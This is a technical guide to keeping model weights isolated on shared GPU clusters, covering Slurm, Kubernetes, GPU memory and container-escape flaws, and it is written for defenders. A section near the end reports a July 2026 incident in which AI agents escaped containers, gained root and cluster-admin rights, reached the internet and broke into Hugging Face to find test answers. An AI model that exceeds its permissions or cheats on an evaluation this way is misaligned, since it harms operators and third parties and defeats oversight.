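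The organisation also has to decide which researchers need Kubernetes access. Those who only train models under Slurm don't, and withholding it from them closes most of the routes above. Researchers who need to run an inference service or a tool that works only on Kubernetes can have a separate namespace that can't mount project A's checkpoints.

Researchers' pods may run on the same machines as Slurm's workers. According to SchedMD's *Workload Isolation*, Slinky doesn't prevent this by default. Setting `taintKubeNodes: true` marks each machine that has a Slurm worker with a taint, and Kubernetes then evicts pods that don't declare a toleration for it. This protects against accidents, but a researcher who writes her own pod description can add the toleration, so the administrator also needs an admission rule that forbids it in researchers' namespaces.

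Two other tools mix the systems more closely:

- With slurm-bridge, also from Slinky, researchers submit Kubernetes pods and Slurm decides when and where they run. The UID and volumes still come from the pod's description, so protecting the checkpoints requires the same pod rules as on a cluster without Slurm.
- Google's K8s Bridge turns jobs submitted with `sbatch` into Kubernetes workloads. Each job gets its own worker pods, and administrators can choose which storage to mount for each partition.

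Slinky's ordinary workers can restrict storage in a similar way, which can keep Ana from loading project A's checkpoints on nodes she shares with outsiders. An administrator creates a `NodeSet` for project A and mounts the checkpoint volume only in its pods, so the checkpoint directory doesn't exist for jobs in the `general` partition. The general login pods must not mount the volume either.

Some hosted systems need extra configuration for this. When a customer attaches a shared filesystem, Verda, a cloud company that offers Slinky, mounts it in the login pod and all the worker pods. SUNK's top-level storage settings also apply to both login and worker pods.

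### How SUNK differs from Slinky

Slinky and SUNK both run `slurmd` in pods, but they handle users differently.

| | Slinky | SUNK |
|---|---|---|
| Finding users | SSSD in the login pods queries the directory | nsscache copies users and groups from the directory |
| User details on workers | Slurm can send them with each job | The local copy supplies them |
| Slurm users | Administrators manage them as on any Slurm cluster | A sync process creates and deletes them |
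| Privileges | `anyuid` in Red Hat's setup; privileged login pods for Enroot | Workers get five added capabilities, including `SYS_ADMIN` |

By default, SUNK gives workers the capabilities `SYS_ADMIN`, which allows mounting filesystems and many other administrative actions, and `SYS_PTRACE`, which allows reading other programs' memory. Ana's job doesn't get them, because Linux removes them when Slurm switches from root to her UID. But someone who becomes root in the pod could use them to read the weights in other users' running jobs. `SYS_ADMIN` also makes it easier to escape from the container. Even the Baseline pod standard forbids both capabilities, so the namespace needs an exception. That is another reason to keep researchers from creating pods there.

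Both systems can require still weaker settings for containers inside Slurm. SUNK supports Enroot with its own AppArmor and seccomp profiles, which restrict what programs may do. However, CoreWeave tells administrators who want to run Docker inside SUNK's workers to make the pods privileged and remove those profiles. SchedMD's *Pyxis Guide* requires the login pod to be privileged if users want to run Enroot there. Every researcher can log in to that pod, so allowing Enroot only on the workers would be safer.

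SUNK comes closer to having a single source for users. An organisation can connect its own login system to CoreWeave's identity service, which gives each person a UID and passes on their SSH key. A change takes about two minutes to reach the cluster, according to CoreWeave's *Manage users with nsscache on SUNK Standard*. CoreWeave then updates Slurm's user list about every 60 seconds. When someone no longer belongs to any group with access to the cluster, this process deletes their Slurm user, along with any administrator level and all their associations.

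The deletion fails if the person still has unfinished jobs in Slurm's records, and SUNK tries again on the next run. An administrator who removes Ana should therefore cancel her jobs by hand. SUNK also puts every new user in one default Slurm account, `cw-sup`, so the administrator still has to create separate associations to restrict a partition to project A.

Managing users centrally gives a few people and programs a great deal of power. Members of the groups listed under `sudoGroups` can run commands as root on the nodes. A program with a read-and-write token for CoreWeave's SCIM API, which manages users, can replace Ana's SSH key and so let someone else log in as her. Anyone who can use such a token, or edit the groups in the organisation's login system, counts as an effective reader.

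nsscache needs only a read token, which can't change users. The token that CoreWeave's web console creates for it expires after 364 days. If nobody replaces it, changes to groups and SSH keys stop reaching the cluster, and a researcher removed the next day could keep her access. Replacing the Secret isn't enough on current versions, because nsscache reads the token only when its pod starts. The administrator has to restart it as well.

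Soperator, from another cloud company, Nebius, instead gives all login and worker nodes one shared root filesystem, which keeps their software identical. Anyone who gains root on one worker and can write to that filesystem could change a program that Ana later runs on another worker, and the program would then have her access to the checkpoints.

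## Keeping users apart on login and compute nodes

Slurm runs Ana's training job under her own UID, and file permissions keep people outside project A from opening the project's checkpoints. Carl, a researcher on another project, can still use the same login node, and his jobs may run on the same compute node as hers. By default, Linux lets him learn a lot about her work, and if she chooses a careless setting, he may be able to run code as her.

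### What one user can learn about another

| Where Carl looks | Command | What he may find |
|---|---|---|
| Running programs | `ps aux` | Everyone's command lines, with checkpoint paths and any password typed as an option |
| Slurm's queue | `squeue`, `scontrol show job` | Job names, owners and working directories |
| Open ports | `ss -tln` | Notebooks, dashboards and model servers that accept connections |
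| Temporary directories | `ls /tmp /dev/shm` | The names of everyone's files, and the contents of any that their owners left readable |

Environment variables are safer than command lines, because only the same user and root can read them.

Most of this gives Carl only hints, but he could get the weights through an open port. Suppose Ana starts a Jupyter notebook, a web page for running code, and turns off its password. Anyone who can connect to it can run commands under her UID and read the checkpoints. On a traditional research cluster, users can connect freely from any node to any other. All 138 researchers outside project A could therefore use her notebook, raising the project's effective readers from 24 to 162.

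### Hiding processes and jobs

Prout and colleagues describe how the Lincoln Laboratory centre closes most of these routes. The main drawbacks of its measures are inconvenience and extra work for administrators. By comparison, the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, slowed systems by 15–40%.

The first measure is a mount option for `/proc`, the directory from which `ps` gets its information. An administrator can set it in `/etc/fstab`:

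```
proc /proc proc defaults,hidepid=2,gid=4500 0 0
```

With `hidepid=2`, ordinary users see only their own processes. The `gid` option exempts one group, here group 4500. Support staff need the exemption to find out whose program is overloading a node, so the centre wrote a tool, `seepid`, that adds approved staff to the group for a single session. Some system services may also need the exemption, so it is sensible to test the setting on one node first.

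This option protected the centre from a Slurm flaw (CVE-2020-27746) before anyone announced it. When a user asked for graphical windows with `--x11`, Slurm ran a short-lived command called `xauth` with a secret, the "magic cookie", as an argument. Wickberg's note on his fix, *X11 forwarding* (2020), explains that the secret could leak through `/proc`. An attacker who read it in time might connect to the user's graphical session, according to Kaplan (2020), who recorded the flaw for Red Hat. Only jobs with `--x11` were at risk, and Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw as low severity, 3.7 out of 10 (*CVE-2020-27746*, 2020). Slurm 19.05.8 and 20.02.6 fixed it. Process hiding also protects secrets that other programs put on their command lines.

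Slurm needs a separate setting, because `squeue` gets its information from the controller:

```
PrivateData=jobs,usage,users
```

This line goes in `slurm.conf`, and sites with an accounting database also need the equivalent in `slurmdbd.conf`. Users then cannot see whose jobs are ahead of theirs, so they may ask support staff more often why their jobs are waiting.

### One user per node

Slurm can let several users' jobs share a compute node. Users can request a whole node for a job with `--exclusive`, but this wastes a lot of hardware when somebody runs hundreds of small jobs. The Lincoln centre instead gives each node to one user at a time, and Slurm fills any remaining space only with that user's other jobs. Sites can do this by adding `ExclusiveUser=YES` to a partition's line in `slurm.conf`.

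Carl then can't look at her processes, connect to her local ports or attack the kernel while her job is running on the node. He also can't crash her job by using up the node's memory. The rule leaves more GPUs idle when many people run small jobs. If 20 researchers each debug a program on one GPU, they fit on three shared nodes with eight GPUs each. Under the one-user rule, they occupy 20 nodes and leave 140 GPUs idle. A site could apply the rule to partitions that handle protected weights and let other work share nodes.

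Giving two users different GPUs in the same server doesn't separate them completely. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes how GPUs compete for the server's main memory. When one GPU transfers data there, another user's reads can take longer, and the delays can reveal something about the first user's workload, even without a direct link between the GPUs. This leaks far less than copying 140 GB of weights would, but whole-node scheduling prevents it by keeping different users from sharing a memory controller.

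The centre also uses a login module, `pam_slurm`, that lets users connect by SSH only to compute nodes where they have a running job. Someone who steals a user's password therefore can't move freely between compute nodes looking for open files and services. SchedMD's newer module, `pam_slurm_adopt`, also ties the SSH session to the job, so the session ends when the job does. Neither module helps on login nodes, data transfer nodes or shared debugging nodes, where many people work at once, so hiding processes is still useful there.

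### A firewall that compares users

An ordinary firewall decides by machine and port number. This doesn't work well on a cluster, where Slurm may put anyone's job on any node and users choose their own ports. Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall*, describe one that compares the people at both ends. It allows a new connection if at least one of these conditions holds:

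- The same user owns both programs.
- The connecting user belongs to the primary group of the program that is listening.
- The listening port is below 1024, which normally only root can open.
- An administrator has exempted one of the two users, usually because it is a system service.

When Carl tries to connect to Ana's notebook, the kernel holds his first packet and passes it to a daemon. The daemon looks up which user owns the notebook and queries Carl's node for the user who is connecting. It then drops the packet because neither the users nor the groups match. If Ana wants colleagues to connect, she can use `newgrp` to make `project_a` her primary group before she starts the notebook. The group's other 11 members can then reach it, and if it has no password, they can run code under her account.

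The second condition is safe only if every user's default primary group contains nobody else. On a cluster where everyone's primary group is `users`, the firewall would let everyone through.

In tests on a 10-gigabit network, the firewall made no visible difference to large transfers, since the daemon examines only the first packet of each connection. Opening 1,000 to 7,000 short connections took about 90% longer with the firewall, and the delay grew sharply with eight or more threads. A library that announces connections in advance reduced the extra time to about 35% for up to five threads. Training programs usually open their connections at the start and keep them open, so the delay should rarely affect them.

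The daemon has to trust the other node's reply. Someone with root access on Carl's node could make Carl's connection look like Ana's, so the firewall only separates users without root access.

Many researchers open notebooks from their laptops through an SSH tunnel, but a badly configured tunnel lets other people on the laptop's network use it too. *MIT SuperCloud Portal Workspace* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2017) describes a web portal that logs users in and applies the firewall's rules before forwarding them to a notebook. The portal has to apply these rules itself because the firewall exempts it as a system service. Jupyter took 4.5 seconds to load through the portal, compared with 3.4 seconds directly, and users found the delay acceptable.

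Prout and colleagues name three routes that remain open. Users can still see the names of files in shared directories such as `/tmp`, even though the centre's file-permission rules protect the contents. Two programs on one node can communicate through abstract Unix sockets, which have a name but no file, so file permissions don't apply to them. Programs can also use InfiniBand directly, bypassing the firewall. Slurm has a plugin that closes the first route on compute nodes by giving each job its own `/tmp` and `/dev/shm`. The plugin deletes both directories after the job, including any copies of checkpoints left there.

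### What a job leaves on the GPU

Linux represents each GPU as a device file, such as `/dev/nvidia0`, which every user on the node can usually open. Slurm sets the `CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES` variable to specify which GPUs a program should use, but a user can change it. Where users share nodes, the Lincoln centre changes the permissions on each device file so that only the user assigned that GPU can open it. Slurm can also block access to devices not assigned to a job if an administrator sets `ConstrainDevices=yes` in `cgroup.conf`.

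GPUs also need to be cleared between users. A 140 GB model fits on two 80 GB GPUs with about 70 GB on each. If that data stayed there after Ana's job, the next user of either GPU could read half the model. Prout and colleagues write that data stays in a GPU's memory and registers (the small, fast stores next to the arithmetic units) when the GPU passes to another user. The centre therefore clears each GPU with the vendor's tools in Slurm's epilog, a script that runs when a job ends.

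This warning seems too broad for the main memory of NVIDIA's GPUs. According to a comment in NVIDIA's driver source code from 2023, the driver by default scrubs memory when a program frees it, on all chips since GK110 (2012). A user's measurements in *16GB cudaMalloc() on A10 (24GB) takes ~300-400ms after previous cudaFree*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, are consistent with this. Reserving 16 GB took 20–30 milliseconds at first, but 300–400 if he had freed the same amount just before. After a one-second pause, it was fast again. Another participant believed that CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, scrubs freed memory at some point before its next use.

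Administrators shouldn't rely on memory scrubbing alone. The same source code includes a setting that turns scrubbing off, and the comment covers freed memory, not registers. A process that survives the end of its job hasn't freed its memory, so the epilog has to kill leftover processes before it clears the GPU. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), scrubbing before reuse is part of the design of NVIDIA's confidential computing mode.

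Other GPUs may behave differently. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* describes an option in AMD's driver that clears registers and local memory between jobs. The option makes programs take turns on the GPU, which slows them down when several share one. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-36353* (2025) records a flaw, rated 6.5 out of 10 for severity, that could let a malicious process read data another process had left in a GPU's global memory.

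### Sharing one GPU

Small evaluations and notebooks often need only part of a GPU. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* describes how programs can share one by taking turns or by dividing the hardware with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). *GPU Concurrency* (Searles, 2021) compares MIG with a third method, the Multi-Process Service (MPS), which runs several programs at once.

| | Time-slicing | MPS | MIG |
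|---|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation | No | Yes | Yes |
| One program's errors can't affect another | No | No | Yes |
| Guaranteed memory bandwidth | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum number of partitions | Set by the administrator | 48 | 7 |

With time-slicing, each process normally still has its own address space, so Carl's program can't simply read Ana's data. But Kubernetes' documentation for its NVIDIA driver warns that all the containers share the GPU's memory, and one can disrupt the others by taking too much. MIG separates programs much more thoroughly. According to NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide*, each instance has its own path through the memory system, including its own cache banks and memory controllers.

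MIG has weaknesses too. *PAGE404* (2026), a paper about breaking GPU isolation, cites papers from 2023 and 2026 that challenge MIG's separation. MIG also isn't available on every card. In the Austrian cluster, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues can use it to divide their H200 GPUs but not their L40S cards. MIG is a reasonable choice for colleagues with similar access. If only one of two users may read the weights, the two users should have separate GPUs, and preferably separate nodes.

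### Traffic that bypasses the firewall

Large training jobs exchange data by RDMA (remote direct memory access). A program first registers a region of its memory with the network card and receives a key, which a program on another node needs to read or write that region. The kernels help set up the connection, but the data doesn't pass through them, so an ordinary Linux firewall can't filter it.

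The Lincoln firewall still stops most unwanted RDMA traffic, because most programs first open a normal TCP connection to exchange the details they need. If the firewall blocks that connection, the transfer never starts. However, a program can instead use InfiniBand's own connection manager, which the firewall doesn't cover. Two cooperating users could write such a program to move weights from one job to another. Reading the memory of a user who isn't cooperating is harder, because the attacker needs the key to that memory.

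InfiniBand's partition keys let an administrator block this traffic in the network. The subnet manager, the program that configures the network, gives each port a list of keys. Every packet carries a key, and the receiving card discards the packet if that key isn't on its list. Switches can make the same check. An administrator could put project A's 16 nodes in one partition, the general nodes in another, and the storage servers in both. Carl's job on a general node then couldn't exchange RDMA traffic with project A's nodes, whichever connection method he used.

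InfiniBand networks normally start with a default partition that contains every node. Limited members of a partition can communicate with full members, such as the subnet manager's machine, but not with each other. Unless the administrator reduces ordinary nodes to limited membership in the default partition, they can still communicate through it, so creating new partitions does not isolate them.

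Partition keys separate nodes from one another, but every user on a node can use that node's keys. The keys therefore work best when nodes are reserved or limited to one user at a time. On Ethernet networks that carry RDMA, administrators can separate nodes with virtual networks and access lists on the switches.

### Containers that run as the user

Access to Docker can undo all of this separation, because its background service usually runs as root. Carl could start a container that mounts the node's entire disk, become root inside it, and change any file on the node. An administrator should therefore treat everyone in the Linux group `docker` as having root on that machine. Docker's rootless mode avoids this.

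Research clusters mostly use other tools:

| Tool | How a user starts a container | Who it runs as |
|---|---|---|
| Apptainer (formerly Singularity) | Runs an image file like a normal program | The user |
| Enroot with Pyxis | Adds `--container-image` to `srun` or `sbatch` | The user |
| Docker with its usual service | Sends a request to the service | Root, unless the request or image names another user |

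Pyxis is a Slurm plugin that makes Slurm's helper process start Enroot. On the Austrian cluster, a job that doesn't specify an image runs directly on the node, while notebooks always run in a container. At Lincoln, users build Apptainer images on their own computers, where they have administrator rights, and copy them to the cluster. Prout and colleagues warn that old images accumulate in shared directories and that containers often contain outdated, vulnerable code.

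Apptainer and Enroot don't hide a user's files from her own programs, including any AI agent she runs, because research containers often mount the shared filesystems. But file permissions and the user-based firewall still apply inside the container.

A site can keep users away from Docker and still depend on it for its own services. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues run their shared language models with Docker's daemon, which runs as root. One trusted service account reserves the GPUs through Slurm and starts the containers. Anyone who can log in as that account, or edit the commands it runs, could become root on the GPU nodes. If a similar cluster held project A's checkpoints, all of those people would count as effective readers.

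### Applying the measures to Kubernetes nodes

| Measure under Slurm | Closest equivalent in Kubernetes |
|---|---|
| Hidden processes | Each pod has its own process list unless it sets `hostPID: true` |
| Private scheduler data | Roles that let researchers list pods only in their own namespaces |
| One user per node | Nodes reserved for one project, with an admission rule that keeps other pods off |
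| SSH only with a running job | No SSH to nodes, and tight control of `pods/exec` |
| User-based firewall | Network policies, which compare pods and namespaces instead of users |
| GPU device permissions | The device plugin, which gives a container only the GPUs that Kubernetes assigned to it |
| Clearing in the epilog | A cleanup step that the site has to add, since Kubernetes has no epilog |
| InfiniBand partitions | The same partitions, on reserved nodes |
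| Containers that run as the user | The Restricted pod standard, and no access to the container runtime's socket |

Copying example files can weaken these protections. NVIDIA's guide to time-slicing includes a test program whose pods set `hostPID: true`, so they can see every process on the node. The Baseline standard forbids this setting, so an administrator might relax the standard for the whole namespace to make the test work.

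Network policies have the same gap as the Lincoln firewall. They normally filter only IP traffic, so they can't restrict what a pod sends by RDMA if it has direct access to an InfiniBand card.

GPU assignment also needs a test. On some installations, a container that requests no GPU can get every GPU on the node by setting `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES=all`, because NVIDIA's container runtime accepts this variable from unprivileged containers. An administrator can start a pod with this setting and no GPU request from an ordinary researcher's account, then run `nvidia-smi -L` in it. The command should fail or list no GPUs.

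## Limiting what root on one node can reach

The node's kernel enforces file permissions, process hiding and the user-based firewall, so someone with root can get around all three. In the example cluster, any of the 138 researchers outside project A could take its weights after becoming root on a node where the project's jobs run, usually through a flaw in the kernel or in the software that starts containers. Security researchers found so many of these flaws in 2025 and 2026 that an administrator should expect an intruder to gain root on a node at some point and should limit what the intruder can reach from it.

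### Shared kernels and virtual machines

A program makes system calls to the kernel to do anything outside its own memory, such as opening a file or sending data. Linux has more than 300 of them. All the containers on a node send their calls to the same kernel, which also keeps the records that separate one container from another. If a flaw in one call lets a program change the kernel's memory, the program can change those records or make itself root on the node.

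A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so a program that exploits that kernel becomes root only inside the virtual machine. To escape, it needs a second flaw, either in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or in the virtual disks and network cards the hypervisor provides. These present a much smaller attack surface than the full set of system calls.

Hypervisors have flaws too. EGI is a federation of mostly European research computing centres, and its Software Vulnerability Group (SVG) warns them about urgent problems. EGI SVG's *Linux kernel “Januscape” vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw (CVE-2026-53359) that let a virtual machine crash its host or take it over. Sites that couldn't yet install a new kernel had to stop every virtual machine on a host before applying the temporary protection.

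### What an intruder finds on a node

| On the node | What root gets from it | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of running jobs, including GPU memory | The weights those jobs have loaded | Keep sensitive and untrusted jobs on different nodes |
| Mounted filesystems | The files of every user whose UID the storage servers accept from this node | Mount a project's directory only on its own nodes |
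| Service account tokens in pods | Each account's rights, wherever they apply | Keep powerful service accounts off GPU nodes |
| The kubelet's own credential | Descriptions and Secrets of the pods on this node | Leave Kubernetes' node restrictions on |
| The machine's role in a cloud service | Whatever the cloud lets that machine do | Give the role no access to checkpoints |
| Slurm's shared key | The ability to submit jobs as any user | Use a separate Slurm cluster, with its own key, for sensitive work |

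An intruder with root on a node can often take the model weights from its memory or mounted storage. Credentials on the node let the intruder move to other nodes. An intruder who finds nothing useful can wait for the next job and change the programs it runs.

Kubernetes can restrict each kubelet to the objects its own pods need. This takes two settings on the API server: the `Node` authorization mode and the `NodeRestriction` admission plugin. On a cluster that an administrator installed with the standard tool `kubeadm`, root on a worker node can test the restriction like this:

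```
kubectl --kubeconfig=/etc/kubernetes/kubelet.conf get secrets --all-namespaces
```

The API server should answer "Forbidden". If it prints a list, losing one node means losing every Secret in the cluster.

Kubernetes doesn't control the machine's cloud role, so administrators need to secure it separately. On many cloud services, a program can get the machine's credentials from a fixed local address, and an ordinary pod may be able to do this without root. Administrators should block pods from that address. They should also give each job short-lived credentials for its own project's storage, so that the machine's role doesn't need access to that storage.

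Slurm has no equivalent of the kubelet restriction because every compute node holds the shared key. Reserving nodes for project A protects the memory of its jobs, but an intruder on any other node can still use the key.

### Flaws in NVIDIA's container software

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes a node's GPUs and driver libraries available inside containers. Part of this setup runs as root on the node while the container is starting. A hostile image that can interfere with the setup may take over the node, which is a serious problem on a cluster where researchers choose their own images.

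The best-known case is CVE-2025-23266. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, from a cloud security company that Google owns, gives its severity as 9.0 out of 10 and describes how an image could give its author full root access to the machine. The affected versions are the toolkit up to 1.17.7 and the GPU Operator, which installs NVIDIA's software on Kubernetes nodes, up to 25.3.0. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in versions 1.17.8 and 25.3.1. (Wiz lists 25.3.1 as affected too, but NVIDIA's entry in the public vulnerability record stops at 25.3.0.)

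Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, according to The Hacker News. That figure reflects how widely organisations use the toolkit more than how many an attacker could have broken into, because the attacker also has to get a malicious image onto the machine. Wiz notes that the machine doesn't have to be reachable from the internet. It recommends patching first wherever people run images from untrusted or public sources, and on a research cluster that usually means every GPU node.

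Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz published the details two days later. An administrator who waited for the next monthly maintenance day would have run vulnerable nodes for weeks after the details were public.

The toolkit has had similar flaws before and since. CVE-2024-0132, also rated 9.0, could give an image access to the node's files. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, it affected versions up to 1.16.1 in their default configuration. Wiz later found a way around the fix (CVE-2025-23359, rated 8.3). Another flaw, CVE-2026-24260, followed in July 2026, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722 · Nvidia · Container Toolkit+1* (2026) rates it at 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions through 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed, so a cluster that stopped updating after the 2025 repair is vulnerable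 again. The command `nvidia-ctk --version` prints the installed version.

A job can also attack a node through NVIDIA's GPU driver, because the driver runs as part of the kernel and every GPU job sends it commands. On 16 October 2025, EGI SVG's *CRITICAL risk NVIDIA use-after-free vulnerabilities* (2025) gave sites until 24 October to deal with two driver flaws (CVE-2025-23280 and CVE-2025-23330) that had a public exploit. Administrators can usually update the toolkit while jobs are running, because it does its work when a container starts, but they have to wait until no job is using the GPUs to replace the driver.

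### The Linux kernel flaws of 2026

From late April 2026, security researchers published a series of Linux flaws that let an ordinary local user become root. Over 68 days, EGI SVG issued at least eight critical kernel advisories with deadlines, starting with *CRITICAL risk Linux kernel vulnerability* (2026). Each advisory required sites to install a fixed kernel, apply a temporary mitigation or take the affected machines out of service. Sites that didn't act or respond risked suspension from the federation.

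| Flaw | Identifier | Advisory | Issued | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | CVE-2026-31431 | EGI-SVG-2026-12 | 30 April | 13 May |
| Dirty Frag | CVE-2026-43284 | EGI-SVG-2026-14 | 8 May | 16 May |
| Another flaw with the same mitigation as Dirty Frag | CVE-2026-46300 | EGI-SVG-2026-15 | 13 May | 21 May |
| Reading of confidential files | CVE-2026-46333 | EGI-SVG-2026-17 | 15 May | 23 May |
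| A flaw in the packet filter `nf_tables` | CVE-2026-23111 | EGI-SVG-2026-23 | 10 June | 18 June |
| A flaw in network traffic control | CVE-2026-46331 | EGI-SVG-2026-25 | 23 June | 4 July |
| DirtyClone | CVE-2026-43503 | EGI-SVG-2026-27 | 26 June | 4 July |
| Januscape | CVE-2026-53359 | EGI-SVG-2026-30 | 7 July | 15 July |

Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw, shows why sharing a kernel matters. The kernel keeps recently read files in memory and uses the same copies for every container on the node. The flaw let users change the in-memory copies of files they were only allowed to read, including programs that run as root. It affected most versions of Linux since 2017, according to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), and a researcher at the security company Theori found it with the help of AI. For Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), an engineer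 tested the flaw from inside an OpenShift container and concluded that a cluster's default controls probably wouldn't stop it.

CVE-2026-46333 let any local user read files such as a machine's private SSH keys without becoming root. A similar flaw could also expose Slurm's shared key.

The `nf_tables` flaw mainly threatened sites that had put off rebooting. OSG (2026), a US research computing consortium, says the flaw was disclosed in February, and by June public exploits could break out of containers. EGI SVG directed its June advisory at machines that still relied on mitigations against the earlier flaws. Machines that had rebooted into a recent kernel were already safe. A mitigation typically blocks one part of the kernel, while a new kernel also fixes flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

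Sources sometimes differ on how urgent a known flaw is. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* has nine entries up to early July and marks two, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll (CVE-2026-46242), as actively exploited. In *Linux kernel vulnerability “Bad Epoll”* (2026), EGI SVG set no deadline for Bad Epoll and wrote that it could lead to root "in principle". It is safer to follow more than one source and act on the most serious rating.

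Attackers also exploit old flaws. On 5 June 2026, CSA Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) warned that attackers were escaping from containers through CVE-2022-0492, four years after a fix became available.

Even a site that installs every update immediately can still be vulnerable, because flaws are sometimes made public before a fix is available. On 20 and 21 October 2026, a vulnerability research programme sent reports on six flaws to public mailing lists as well as to the developers. Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*, reports that one of them came with a working root exploit before the Linux developers had merged a fix. TuxCare, a Linux support company, used the exploit to gain root on current versions of AlmaLinux, Debian and Ubuntu. By 23 October, AlmaLinux had patched kernels in testing but none ready for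 production.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke through several layers of isolation in OpenAI's research environment. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol with some of their usual safeguards off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents, without the company intending it, reached the public internet through a shared service for software packages and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, to look for answers to their test tasks.

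The agents also separately attacked OpenAI's own machines. On 19 July, they escaped a container and became root on its node. From there they moved through the connected environment and became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster, which gave them access to credentials for other internal services. An alert that day started OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI's monitoring had also raised an alert on 27 June about agents' activity on the internal network, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

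The agents got from the container to the node through a publicly known kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) dates the flaw's disclosure to 1 July and reports that all of Red Hat's fixes were released by 14 July. According to UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*, a working demonstration had been public since 4 July. The attack came on 19 July, 18 days after disclosure and five days after Red Hat finished releasing fixes, although other Linux distributions have their own schedules. A site that began a ten-day update on 14 July would still have had vulnerable nodes when the attack came.

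At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one pod to having administrative access to several clusters in under 13 hours. One agent used a node's own credentials to read information about that node and its pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests for Secrets and broader lists of objects. Other agents got further because a service account on a compromised worker could read a much more powerful credential. Restricting what a node may do is worthwhile, but one service account with excessive rights can let an attacker bypass the restriction.

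OpenAI made three kinds of changes that other clusters could copy:

- **Isolation:** Untrusted or high-risk code written by models now has to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends the stronger isolation to software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. Earlier, according to OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, the company used gVisor, a lighter kind of sandbox, for some higher-risk tasks.
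- **Network access:** Two independent layers of controls restrict each high-risk workload, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster. A workload shouldn't be able to change its own limits. OpenAI also removed the shared package service from the container environment it uses for research, since the agents had gone through that service when they couldn't reach the internet directly.
- **Standing privileges:** These are rights that an account has all the time, whether or not it needs them. OpenAI reduced them and removed other shared services that an intruder could use to get from one workload to another.

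It also moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

OpenAI reported that the new controls caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many workloads were waiting to move to the new environment. Much of the delay came from adding isolation to systems already in use, so a new cluster could probably include the same isolation with less delay and expense.

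### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it stops | What it doesn't stop | Cost for GPU work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast patching | Known flaws that have a fix | New flaws, and attacks before the reboot | Idle nodes and interrupted jobs |
| User namespaces for pods | Root in a container from automatically being root on the node | Most attacks on the kernel or GPU driver | Low, if the storage supports them |
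| gVisor | Most attacks on the node's kernel | Attacks on the GPU driver | Slower system calls, and limited support for drivers and fast networks |
| Virtual-machine sandbox | An attack on the guest's kernel from reaching the node | Hypervisor flaws, and theft of anything inside the same virtual machine | Setup of GPUs and network cards, slower starts, memory set aside for each guest |
| Separate nodes for each level of trust | Access to another level's memory and local files | Routes through shared storage, keys or administrators | GPUs that sit idle when their project has no work |

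Kubernetes gives a pod its own user namespace if the pod spec sets `hostUsers: false`. Root in the container (UID 0) then maps to an unprivileged UID on the node. A process that escapes through a misconfigured mount has few rights on the node, but one that compromises the kernel can still become root. The filesystem must support this UID mapping, and many network filesystems have not supported it, so administrators should test it with the volumes that hold checkpoints.

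Letting ordinary users create user namespaces can make a node less secure, because inside a new namespace they have some of root's powers over the network, and several of the 2026 exploits needed those powers. Red Hat explains how to disable user namespaces for everyone, but warns that this breaks rootless containers. Enroot and Apptainer often depend on user namespaces too.

EGI SVG suggests a narrower restriction for several of the flaws, which is to disable only network namespaces. On a Slurm node, an administrator can do that with this command:

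```
sysctl -w user.max_net_namespaces=0
```

The limit on network namespaces also applies to root, so it can't be used on Kubernetes nodes, where the container runtime must create one for each pod. On those nodes, the default seccomp filter, which the Restricted pod standard requires, normally stops ordinary containers from creating namespaces.

gVisor handles most of a container's system calls itself, so the program inside rarely reaches the node's kernel. GPU work is an exception, because gVisor passes the program's GPU commands on to NVIDIA's driver on the node. It supports only certain driver versions and functions. A team should therefore test its real training code, including traffic between nodes, before it relies on gVisor.

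In a virtual machine with a GPU attached, the driver runs in the guest, so an attacker who exploits it gains control of the guest's kernel but still has to escape from the virtual machine. The guest usually needs a whole GPU or a hardware slice of one, and its network card must be assigned in a similar way to keep its speed. If a training job and an untrusted agent share a guest, root in that guest can still read the model's weights.

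Running the untrusted code in a virtual machine often makes more sense than running the training job in one. Code that an AI agent writes to process files or test a program usually needs no GPU, so it can run in small virtual machines on ordinary servers. The agent can send its requests to the model over the network. The training nodes keep their full speed, and the agent's code never runs on a machine that has the weights in memory.

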